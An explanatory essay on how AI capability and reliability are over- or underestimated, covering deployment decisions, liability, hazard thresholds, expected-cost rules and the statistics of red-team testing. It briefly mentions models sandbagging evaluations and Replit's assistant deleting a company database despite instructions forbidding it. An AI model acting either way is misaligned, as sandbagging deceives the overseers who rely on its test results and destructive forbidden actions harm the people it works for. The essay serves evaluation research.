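# Overestimating and underestimating AI capability: which errors matter for deployment, liability and hazard thresholds

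## Two ways to be wrong about what an AI system can do

Hospitals, companies, courts and governments act on estimates of what artificial intelligence systems can do, and those estimates can be too high or too low. People who overestimate a system's abilities or reliability tend to rely on it until it fails them. Those who underestimate its abilities may leave a useful system unused, or release a dangerous one without safeguards. Which error matters more depends on the decision being made.

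The same test score can lead one person to overestimate an AI system and another to underestimate it. Suppose a company builds Larch, a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) for medicine and biology. Testers run it on a benchmark, a standardised set of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmark has 500 written questions, on topics from drug doses to the handling of viruses. Larch gets one attempt at each question, without tools, and answers 80 percent correctly. A hospital manager notices that junior doctors average 75 percent and lets Larch answer nurses' questions overnight with nobody checking. The company's safety team requires extra safeguards against misuse for any model that scores 90 percent or more. Because Larch scored 80, the company releases it without them.

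Both decisions go badly. The nurses type hurried, abbreviated questions that look nothing like the exam, and Larch gets only 60 percent of them right. When two nurses ask the same thing, they sometimes get different doses. Meanwhile, outsiders connect Larch to a search engine, let it try each benchmark question several times, and reach 95 percent. The original 80 percent was counted correctly, but it was higher than Larch's accuracy on the ward and lower than what Larch could reach for someone prepared to work at it.

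### Capability and reliability

The manager and the safety team needed to know different things. Capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, not what it usually does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, tying it to performance "in specific conditions". Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at a task under the conditions in which people use it.

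A lower pass rate can mean that a model can do fewer tasks or that it does them less reliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with ten tasks and four attempts at each. At first, a model solves nine tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none, for a pass rate of 90 percent. Under harder working conditions, it might still solve six tasks every time but never solve the other four, so it can do fewer tasks but remains reliable on those six. Or it might solve the same nine tasks on some attempts but none of them on all four, so it can still do all nine, but not reliably. If the successes in the second case total 24 out of 40 attempts, the pass rate is 60 percent in both cases, and that figure alone doesn't show which loss has occurred.

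Repeated attempts widen the gap. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* (*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, 2025). If *p* is 20 percent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 89 percent, while the chance that all ten succeed is about one in ten million. The 89 percent figure matters to an attacker who can see when an attempt has worked and loses little when it hasn't, whereas a hospital ward gets one attempt per patient and so has only a 20 percent chance of success each time.

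In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether reliability rises with capability. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents, meaning systems that take actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking. One benchmark had 165 general office and research tasks; the other had 26 simulated airline customer-service cases. They ran every task five times, and also reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail. Success rates rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, and hardly at all on the office and research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run as larger ones. The researchers admit that two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, are a narrow base, and their overall reliability score averages measures that they chose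 themselves. The size of the lag may well differ elsewhere, but these results give buyers no reason to assume that a more capable model will be proportionately more reliable.

Some philosophers include reliability in the definition of capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no position on whether models are agents. Capability is still distinct from reliability in deployment on their account, because the model only has to succeed reliably under appropriate background conditions, which can differ greatly from those on a hospital ward at night.

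### What a score measures

A test score depends on both the model and its set-up. Harding and Sharadin treat the model itself as a mathematical function that takes a string of text fragments and assigns a number to every possible next fragment. The background conditions include the rule for choosing among those fragments, the prompt (the wording of the instructions and question), the content filters and any tools. Changing these can change the test score even when the model stays the same. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes the settings, tools and computing budget in its description of a test, along with the model's name and version.

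Elicitation is the work of improving these conditions to get a system's best performance. It can mean better prompts, added tools, further training or more computing time. The company's testers had done almost none, and the outsiders who did some took Larch from 80 to 95 percent.

Published research often omits details of how a model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim without these details is a claim about only one testing configuration. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through intermediate steps before answering, only 21.2 percent disclosed whether that feature was on or off. They estimate that about half of all abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. Their audit cannot show that any particular conclusion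 is wrong, since they did not rerun the experiments with better models or settings.

The test also has to resemble how the system will be used. Larch passed an exam written in tidy prose but was then used on text with abbreviations. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the testers have only Yuan vases, the result is evidence about his claim only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike.

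All this makes a failed test harder to interpret than a passed one. Larch can do something if it would succeed in some suitable set-up, so one success is direct evidence of the capability, while a failure rules out only the set-up tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on capability, meaning a minimum level the system can reach, but no upper bound. Their best example is GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, which at first exploited 5 percent of the flaws on a test of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. Another team then gave the same model new scaffolding, software that supplies tools and a way of working, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and 100 percent with several.

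*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model may be unable to answer a question in the format a test requires, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. In experiments, researchers have also observed sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during a test.

Failure to elicit a capability is some evidence that a system lacks it. A claim of inability is much better supported when skilled testers have tried many set-ups, with good tools and a large budget, and all of them failed, than when someone has spent one afternoon with one prompt. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse by people, testers only have to find what an attacker could find, though they doubt that current testing achieves even that. A weak test is not evidence of hidden danger either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that the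 limits of testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous capability exists.

A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the subject but fails from anxiety. A model can do the equivalent of cheating if its training data contained the test questions, or if it finds a shortcut through multiple-choice answers. For this reason, Harding and Sharadin's account also requires that success not be a coincidence, as summarized in *Just aware enough* (2026). A tester who suspects that questions have leaked can write new ones, but has no comparable remedy when a model fails because nobody has thought of the right set-up. A pass is therefore still stronger evidence of ability than a failure is of inability. Yet according to *Anthropocentric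 bias in language model evaluation*, researchers who study language models question whether a score reflects ability almost only when the score is good.

For reliability, the imbalance more or less reverses. One correct dose is weak evidence that Larch will get the next one right, but one dangerous dose is a strong reason to take it off the ward until someone finds out how often it makes such errors.

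### Three decisions and what each needs to know

The manager had to decide whether the system worked well enough to deploy for these users. That depends on the job as well as the system. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) makes the comparison with an athlete who can jump two metres and now faces a jump of three. AI systems' abilities are uneven in ways that are hard to predict by intuition, so an employer has to measure the demands of the job and the abilities of the system separately before matching them.

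Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on supervision. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a person who checks its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. The manager therefore needed to know Larch's error rate on real questions from nurses, and to have some idea of how bad the errors were and who would catch them.

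Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. If one of Larch's doses harmed a patient, a court would use the evidence available at the time to decide who should have known what, and who pays. It would ask whether the company told the hospital that its test allowed one attempt per question and used exam prose, and whether the hospital should have run a trial on its own questions first. Whether a defendant was careless is a separate question from whether it was wrong about the system, since either can be true without the other. Bengio and colleagues call it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because developers do not publish everything about how they manage risk, and several parties share the responsibility, from the model's developer to the person who typed the question.

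The safety team's rule was a hazard threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards, restricted access or a halt. The decision depends on whether a capable user could cause severe harm with the system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's method. Staff first work out plausible ways someone could cause severe harm with a model, then define the level of capability at which that becomes possible and map it to a score on a set of tests. If the model scores lower, the developer can argue that it cannot do the harm and needs no special safeguards.

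That argument rests entirely on a failed test, and Shah and colleagues accept that it needs more support because an attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating such results as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin above them. The safety team would have learned very little from Larch's average performance on a ward. However, crossing a threshold does not show that a model has used the capability or will use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the ability to complete a task from the tendency to attempt it.

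An estimate of an AI system's capability can be too high or too low, whether the use is beneficial or harmful. The story of Larch is therefore too simple in pairing deployment with overestimates and hazard thresholds with underestimates.

| | Beneficial use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimate too high** | Rabanser and colleagues recount how Replit's AI assistant deleted a company's working database despite instructions that forbade it. | Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. If the models gave no such help, this was a false alarm. |
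| **Estimate too low** | Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinician who reads that AI "fails at clinical diagnosis", when the study tested only a small model without tools or reasoning. | Barnett and Thiergart describe how GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5 percent of a set of software flaws to 71 percent once testers changed the scaffolding. |

The entry on biological weapons is conditional because confirmed false alarms are hard to find. The developers said only that they could not rule out their models helping a novice build a weapon. One would expect a year without an attack whether the safeguards worked or there was nothing to guard against. Even so, a needless safeguard harms people such as the vaccine researcher whose legitimate question the model refuses to answer. An overestimate can therefore lead to a mistake about a hazard threshold, just as an underestimate can lead to a mistake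 about deployment when the clinician turns down a tool that would have caught a disease. A court may have to deal with either error, since a developer may have overstated what its product could do or tested it too weakly to notice how it could help a criminal.

Scholars of AI ethics have mostly warned against overestimating AI, especially products that cannot do the job their sellers describe, while AI safety researchers have mostly warned against underestimating it. Many people have both concerns. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, for instance, co-wrote the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues and contributed to the safety report that Bengio chaired.

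## How the cost of each error sets the standard of evidence

No test would have made the hospital manager or Larch's safety team certain what the system would do, so they had to decide how much evidence was enough. That depends on how bad each mistake would be, and the calculation takes only a few lines.

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that Larch has the dangerous capability. If the safety team leaves the safeguards off, it makes a mistake only if the capability is present. The expected cost of leaving them off, meaning the cost of the mistake multiplied by its probability, is therefore *p* × C(miss). If the team adds the safeguards, it makes a mistake only if the capability is absent, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). Adding them is the cheaper choice when

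*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The team should then add safeguards once the probability that Larch is dangerous exceeds 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 percent. At 2 percent, safeguards are the better choice even though Larch is 98 percent likely to be harmless. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 without safeguards and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 with them.

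For the manager, let *q* be the probability that Larch is adequate for the ward, which might mean that it gets fewer than one dose in a thousand wrong. Relying on it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × C(wrongly relying), and declining it costs *q* × C(wrongly declining). The manager should rely on Larch when

*q* > C(wrongly relying) / (C(wrongly relying) + C(wrongly declining))

If wrongly relying on Larch costs nine times as much as wrongly declining to, the manager should rely on it only if the probability that its error rate is below one in a thousand is above 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent. The 90 percent refers to the manager's confidence about the error rate, not the share of questions Larch has to answer correctly.

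Both formulas apply the same rule, dividing the loss from wrongly acting by the sum of the losses from both errors. The team adds safeguards even if there is only a slim chance they are needed, because a needless safeguard does less harm than a missing one. The manager is deciding whether to rely on Larch and needs strong evidence first, since misplaced reliance would do more harm than needlessly avoiding it.

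| Cost of wrongly acting, compared with wrongly holding back | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1/999 as much | 0.1% |
| 1/99 as much | 1% |
| 1/9 as much | 10% |
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times as much | 90% |
| 99 times as much | 99% |

The costs can change while the system stays the same. If a pharmacist checks every dose, wrongly relying on Larch might cost only three times as much as wrongly declining it, which lowers the manager's standard from 90 to 75 percent. The safety team's standard depends on which safeguard it is considering. Cancelling the release might cost 11 times as much as blocking questions about viruses, and would make sense only at a probability above 10 percent. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) says of regulation generally that nobody can work out the cost of intervening by mistake without first naming the intervention.

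Doctors reason the same way about treatment. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty of cancer before they start chemotherapy. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold probability of disease for treatment as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is what treatment does for a patient with the disease and the harm is what it does to a patient without it. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, the threshold is again 1 percent.

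The standard of evidence can even differ from one case to the next. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. If the bank approves a payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2 percent if it is legitimate. If the bank refuses a payment, it gains $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 in goodwill if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 4 percent, but a $50 payment only at about 23 percent.

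Elkan also warns that people easily measure the costs in such a table from different starting points. Each cost in the rule is how much worse the wrong choice is than the right one in the same circumstances. A manager who counts the benefit of an adequate system twice, as a gain from relying on it and as a loss from declining it, doubles the cost of wrongly declining and mistakenly lowers the standard from 90 to 82 percent.

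The rule also determines how demanding a test has to be. Suppose that, before any testing, one in ten models like Larch has the dangerous capability. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless. If the test is so weak that half the dangerous models fail to show the capability, 50 dangerous models get the same result as the 900 harmless ones. A model with that result still has a 5.3 percent chance of being dangerous, well above the 1 percent standard. If better elicitation reduces the share of dangerous models the test misses to one in twenty, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent, and the team can leave the safeguards off. The same negative result can therefore be strong enough evidence for one team and too weak for another whose misses would do more harm.

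### Who should weigh the costs

Someone has to judge how bad each error would be, and philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether scientists should do it. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they must. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

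Carl Hempel named the problem inductive risk in a 1965 essay, which Douglas (2000) discusses in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. A scientist can accept a true hypothesis, reject a false one, accept a false one or reject a true one. Hempel held that value judgements have no bearing on whether evidence supports a hypothesis, but he thought nobody could judge a rule for accepting hypotheses without first assigning values to those four outcomes. When no practical action follows, the relevant values are those of science itself, such as reliable and systematic knowledge.

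In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) drew the opposite conclusion from Rudner's premises. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor might need a very high probability before giving it to a child, while a vet could accept a lower one before giving it to a pet monkey. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, at least one of them may get the wrong advice. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the monkey. The scientist should therefore report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide whether it is high enough, given how bad an error would be.

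Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting that the probability is *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so the scientist must still judge how serious an error would be, only one step later. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He counted the objection among the weightiest difficulties for his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability. Still, his answer seems stronger than Rudner's objection, because a person can be 80 percent confident that ice will hold without having accepted a further proposition about that confidence.

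Douglas's rejoinder is harder to answer because it concerns what scientists do before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin, an industrial pollutant, to rats and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists later re-examined the slides, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once for the paper industry, and the tumour counts changed each time. In the last round, seven experts could not agree and settled the diagnoses by majority vote. If a pathologist counts every borderline growth as harmless, there will be few false alarms but some cancers will be missed, and regulators may then set limits that are too lax. Counting them all as cancers produces more false alarms, and industry pays for needless rules. A regulator who receives only the final figure cannot correct for how the pathologist classified the borderline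 growths.

Douglas finds the same thing in how scientists choose a statistical test and interpret the results. Countries that assumed dioxin has a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that assumed it has none. She thinks the consequences of an error should count only because the scientist might be wrong, and should count less as the chance of error shrinks. She does not think a scientist may prefer a conclusion because it would be convenient. Steele also defends Rudner's conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, arguing that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgements in practice.

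Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject the whole argument. They point out that researchers use a significance test only to decide whether to accept one piece of evidence, whereas a scientific claim needs support from several methods, which can rule out the alternatives without appeal to social values. They also fear that scientists who let such values set their standards would find it harder to agree, since evidence can settle a dispute about tumours but not one about how much industry's profits matter. That is a good reason to keep social values out of textbooks, but it is less useful to a regulator who has only one study and must set a limit this year.

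Larch's testers are in much the same position as the pathologists. They can follow Jeffrey and report a probability, which the hospital and the safety team can each compare with their own standard. But by then they have already decided how many attempts to allow, how to mark a half-right answer and when to stop looking for a better prompt. If they publish the individual answers, readers can mark them again under another standard, but readers still won't have the results of tests that nobody ran. The testers therefore need to know, before they start, which error would harm their readers most.

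### Trading misses for false alarms

Signal detection theory is a statistical account of how to make yes-or-no decisions from imperfect evidence. It starts from the fact that dangerous and harmless cases overlap. Scurich (2022) notes that however accurate an algorithm is at helping decide which airline passengers need extra screening, some harmless people will score higher than some dangerous ones. Officials will therefore make mistakes wherever they set the cutoff. Raising it flags fewer harmless passengers but misses more dangerous ones.

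In this theory, *d′* ("d-prime") measures how well a test separates the two groups. It is the distance between their average scores divided by the spread of scores within each group. Suppose harmless models' scores on a hazard test follow a bell curve centered on 0, dangerous models' scores follow one centered on *d′*, both curves have a spread of 1, and the safety team flags every model that scores above a cutoff.

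| *d′* | Cutoff | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 7% | 69% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

With the weaker test, a stricter standard for clearing models reduces misses but increases false alarms. Only the better test, in the last row, makes both errors rare.

The best cutoff follows from the expected-cost rule. Under Kaivanto's condition, the team should flag a score when its likelihood among dangerous models, divided by its likelihood among harmless ones, exceeds the odds that a model is harmless multiplied by C(false alarm) / C(miss). If one model in ten is dangerous and C(miss) is 99 times C(false alarm), this threshold is 9 × 1/99, or 1/11. The team should therefore clear a model only if its score is at least 11 times as likely to come from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. When *d′* is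 1, this puts the cutoff at about −1.9. The team then misses 0.2 percent of the dangerous models but flags 97 percent of the harmless ones, so it might do almost as well to put safeguards on every model without testing. With a *d′* of 3, it could set the cutoff at 0, miss only 0.1 percent of the dangerous models and flag 50 percent of the harmless ones.

Better tests cost money. Douglas reports that a two-year cancer study of 200 rats, with 50 at each of three doses and 50 given none, cost roughly $3 million. But 50 rats per group are too few to detect that a dose gives cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a rate that would matter a lot in a population of millions. Finding no significant effect in such a study therefore doesn't show that the dose is safe.

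### Where the rule strains

The rule adds up costs without regard to who bears them. In Douglas's case, needless regulation costs the chemical industry money, while lax regulation harms the public's health. An AI company faces a similar temptation to discount harm to others. Suppose it bears the full cost of a false alarm, in lost sales, but only a tenth of the cost of a miss, because strangers bear the rest. A miss then costs the company only 9.9 times as much as a false alarm, so it will wait to act until the probability reaches about 9 percent, although the threshold would be 1 percent if it counted everyone's costs. Liability law can narrow this gap, for instance through the Hand formula in negligence, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected harm.

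Counting everyone's costs does not settle whether it is fair to impose them. A tool that saves a hospital a lot of money but harms a few patients might pass the expected-cost rule, even though the patients never agreed to the risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that safety rules in other industries sometimes make risk acceptable only if the people affected consent, and that US oil and gas facilities must observe stricter limits where schools, hospitals and prisons are at risk. They conclude that regulators have a better claim than companies to decide how much AI risk is acceptable. Distrust of the tests makes agreement harder still because, as Kaivanto shows, people who think the tests are worthless will act only on their own view of the costs. Two groups with different views will therefore reach opposite decisions whatever the testers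 find.

The rule can account for irreversible losses only if the costs include the lost chance to correct a mistake. Suppose the 99-to-1 costs build up evenly over a year, and new tests will settle the question about Larch after three months. If the company could then fix either mistake, each would cost a quarter as much and the standard would stay at 1 percent. But if the company releases the model for anyone to download, it cannot take it back. A miss would still cost 99, while waiting three months for the tests would cost only a quarter as much as a false alarm. The company should therefore wait if the probability of danger is at least about 0.25 percent.

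The rule helps least with catastrophes whose probability nobody knows. If a miss would do a million times as much harm as a false alarm, the standard is about one in a million, and no existing test of an AI model can distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in ten thousand. US aviation guidance does set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for companies to base decisions directly on such limits. They recommended using the limits to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. Rough estimates can still settle a case when all the reasonable ones fall on the same side of the standard. If the standard is 1 percent, estimates ranging from 2 to 20 percent all exceed it, but estimates ranging from 0.1 to 5 percent leave the question open.

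One response is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called minimax. Larch's safety team would then always add safeguards, even against remote dangers, and the manager would never rely on Larch, however good the evidence. Jeffrey called this extreme pessimism, because it amounts to assuming that nature wants to hurt us. But he accepted that it is sometimes wise to be as cautious as possible, and admitted that he could not explain when.

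The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to set a standard of evidence in public policy, though Kaivanto counts more than twenty definitions of it. The weak version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is compatible with the expected-cost rule, because a safety team that acts at a 1 percent probability is acting without certainty, and the term "cost-effective" allows the team to consider the cost of a false alarm. The rule also specifies how much evidence is enough, which the declaration does not.

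Stronger versions depart from the rule. The Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, drops the reference to costs and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A 2002 formulation would forbid any activity that poses a risk of significant harm until scientists show that the harm will not occur. For AI, that would rule out any model for which someone could describe a serious danger, since testers cannot prove that a model lacks a capability. Kaivanto argues that people who hold such views believe some values must never be traded against others, which is like treating a miss as infinitely bad. The loss to the vaccine researcher whose questions the model refuses would then count for nothing, even if the chance of harm were one in a trillion. Some industry advocates make the reverse mistake with an "innovation principle", under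 which speculative harms should never hold back a new technology.

All these calculations treat the decision as final, but many decisions recur. Suppose the manager thinks Larch is 80 percent likely to be adequate. Under the rule she should decline it, at an expected cost of 0.8 if the cost of wrongly declining is 1. A trial that settled the question would be worth almost that much, because she could then rely on Larch if it was adequate and decline it if not. If she simply declined it, she would learn nothing about how well it would have performed. She could instead let Larch draft answers for a month while a pharmacist checked each one before a nurse saw it.

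Kaivanto adds this option to signal detection theory as a middle range of cost ratios in which regulators should watch a product without approving or forbidding it. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under supervision for a limited time and on a small scale, keep the harm from a mistake low enough for regulators to do this. Britain's medicines regulator opened AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI, in 2024. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes can work for particular uses of a general-purpose model, such as answering nurses' questions, but not for the model itself.

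## How one set of test results yields a low estimate and a high one

The manager and the safety team each have to compare a probability with a standard, but testers can only count successes and attempts. Suppose testers ask Larch 50 times to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure, and it fails every time. Its success rate in the test is zero, but its true rate, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed if testing continued indefinitely, could easily be higher. A model that succeeds on average once in a hundred attempts has a 61 percent chance of failing 50 times in a row.

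### What 50 failures rule out

If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − *p*)^50. To find the highest rate that the results leave plausible, the testers work out where that chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

At 95 percent confidence, Larch's true success rate could be as high as 5.8 percent. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, divides 3 by the number of attempts and gives 6 percent. If Larch had succeeded all 50 times, the exact calculation would put the lower bound at 94.2 percent.

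Other results need both bounds. With *k* successes, the upper bound is the success rate that would produce *k* or fewer successes 5 percent of the time, and the lower bound is the rate that would produce *k* or more 5 percent of the time. If Larch succeeds twice in 50 attempts, its observed rate is 4 percent, and the bounds are 0.7 and 12.1 percent. Someone who needs the procedure to work should plan on 0.7 percent, while someone worried that it will work should plan on 12.1 percent.

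The 95 percent means that testers who use this method will set the upper bound too low at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that Larch's rate is below 5.8 percent, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test.

A success rate of 5.8 percent is not reassuring if an attacker can keep trying, because another 50 attempts would produce at least one success 95 percent of the time. Ruling out lower rates takes far more testing, with 299 consecutive failures needed for a rate of 1 percent, 2,995 for 0.1 percent and 29,956 for 0.01 percent.

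*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. Seven of eight public test suites have enough prompts to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent, but none has enough to rule out 0.1 percent, since the largest has only 2,100.

Kaur also calculates how much a clean run, meaning a test with no harmful answers, says about a model's safety. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to 0.1 percent of prompts and a safer model does so half as often. On a test of 520 prompts, the worse model has a clean run 59 percent of the time and the safer one 77 percent, so a clean run barely distinguishes them. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a clean run is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers a miss 100 times as bad as a needless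 delay would want a clean run of about 900 prompts when the worse model's rate is 1 percent, and about 92,000 when it is 0.01 percent. Kaur had to assume the harm rates because developers have published few estimates, so these figures show how much testing a claim would need, not how dangerous any model is.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat absence as a hypothesis that testers have to support, namely that the model's true success rate is below a threshold chosen for safety. They found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials for the thresholds implied by the reports' policy claims. They also describe how testers can check after each attempt whether they have enough evidence to stop, which reduces the average number of trials by up to 40 percent when the capability is absent.

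Testing more capabilities raises the number of clean attempts needed for each one. Suppose a model has 20 dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the threshold, and the testers accept a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing each one. If the tests are independent, the testers have a 64 percent chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest correction Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider divides the 5 percent by 20. The testers then need 597 clean attempts per capability, instead of 299, to rule out a rate of 1 percent.

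### When 50 attempts are not 50 attempts

All these bounds assume that attempts are independent, meaning that once the true rate is known, the result of one attempt doesn't help predict the next. A single fault can break this assumption. If Larch's search tool was down all afternoon, the 50 recorded failures share one cause and should be counted as one failure.

More often, testers write a few tasks and vary the wording. Suppose the 50 attempts were ten versions of each of five tasks, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results on the same task. The standard correction, which Kaur recommends as a rough guide, divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* is the correlation. The divisor is 1.9, so the 50 attempts are equivalent to about 26 independent ones. A statistical model that directly includes the correlation gives an upper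 bound of about 8 percent, up from 5.8. If all ten versions of a task always gave the same result, the testers would have only five independent results, and the upper bound would be 45 percent.

Anthropic's report on Claude 2, one of its early models, shows how published figures can hide this. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts and reported that 4 prompts drew at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can estimate that between 0.3 and 3.1 percent of such prompts would draw a harmful response in five tries, but not what share of all responses would be harmful, which is what matters to users, because Anthropic did not publish how many of the sampled responses were harmful.

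Kaur counts a hundred prompts as one trial when an expert adapts each prompt to the last reply. One good trial of this kind can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose the expert would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. The expert's failure would then be nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. Kaur estimates that a fixed test would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1 percent.

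The 90 and 10 percent figures are invented. To estimate the first, testers need a positive control. They run the campaign against a model known to have the capability and count how often they find it. Developers often build such models, but Kaur says almost none report the result. Without it, nobody can tell whether a campaign found nothing because the model lacks the capability or because the campaign was poor.

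### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Even if testers knew the true success rate exactly, they could report it as very different figures. Suppose Larch succeeds on 60 percent of attempts at a task. The probability of at least one success in eight independent attempts, called pass@8, is 1 − 0.4^8, or 99.9 percent. The probability that all eight succeed, written pass^8, is 0.6^8, or 1.7 percent.

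The 99.9 percent figure applies to an attacker who can retry freely. If he can't tell a working plan from a broken one, he has to pick one of the eight, and his chance of success falls to 60 percent. If each failure carries a 30 percent risk of getting caught and stopped, his chance of ever succeeding is at most 83 percent.

For a patient who relies on a single answer, the relevant figure is the 60 percent chance that it is correct. If her treatment depends on eight answers and any mistake would harm her, the relevant figure is the 1.7 percent chance that all eight are correct.

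These calculations assume that Larch is equally likely to succeed at every task. If it always solved six tasks in ten and never solved the other four, pass@8 and pass^8 would both be 60 percent. The gap between them therefore shows how much a model's results vary from one attempt at a task to the next. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear gap in the agents they tested.

They also scored consistency directly. For each task, they took the share of runs that succeeded, *p*, calculated (2*p* − 1)², and averaged the results. A task that a model always or never solves scores 1, while one it solves three times in five scores 0.04. Consistency was low across all 15 models, even though the researchers had turned off random word choice wherever the software allowed it. Most models still performed well when a tool failed, but many did worse when someone reworded an instruction without changing its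 meaning.

An erratic model would be easier to use if users could tell from its stated confidence which answers to check. Newer models' stated confidence matches their overall success rate better than older models' did. On the general office and research tasks, however, newer models were not noticeably better at expressing more confidence in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, and some of the newest were worse. A ward that sent only Larch's least confident answers to a pharmacist could still miss serious errors.

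### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, builds a required success rate into its best-known measure, the time horizon. It estimates how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to that time. The 50 percent time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model completes tasks of that length in half of its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can run.

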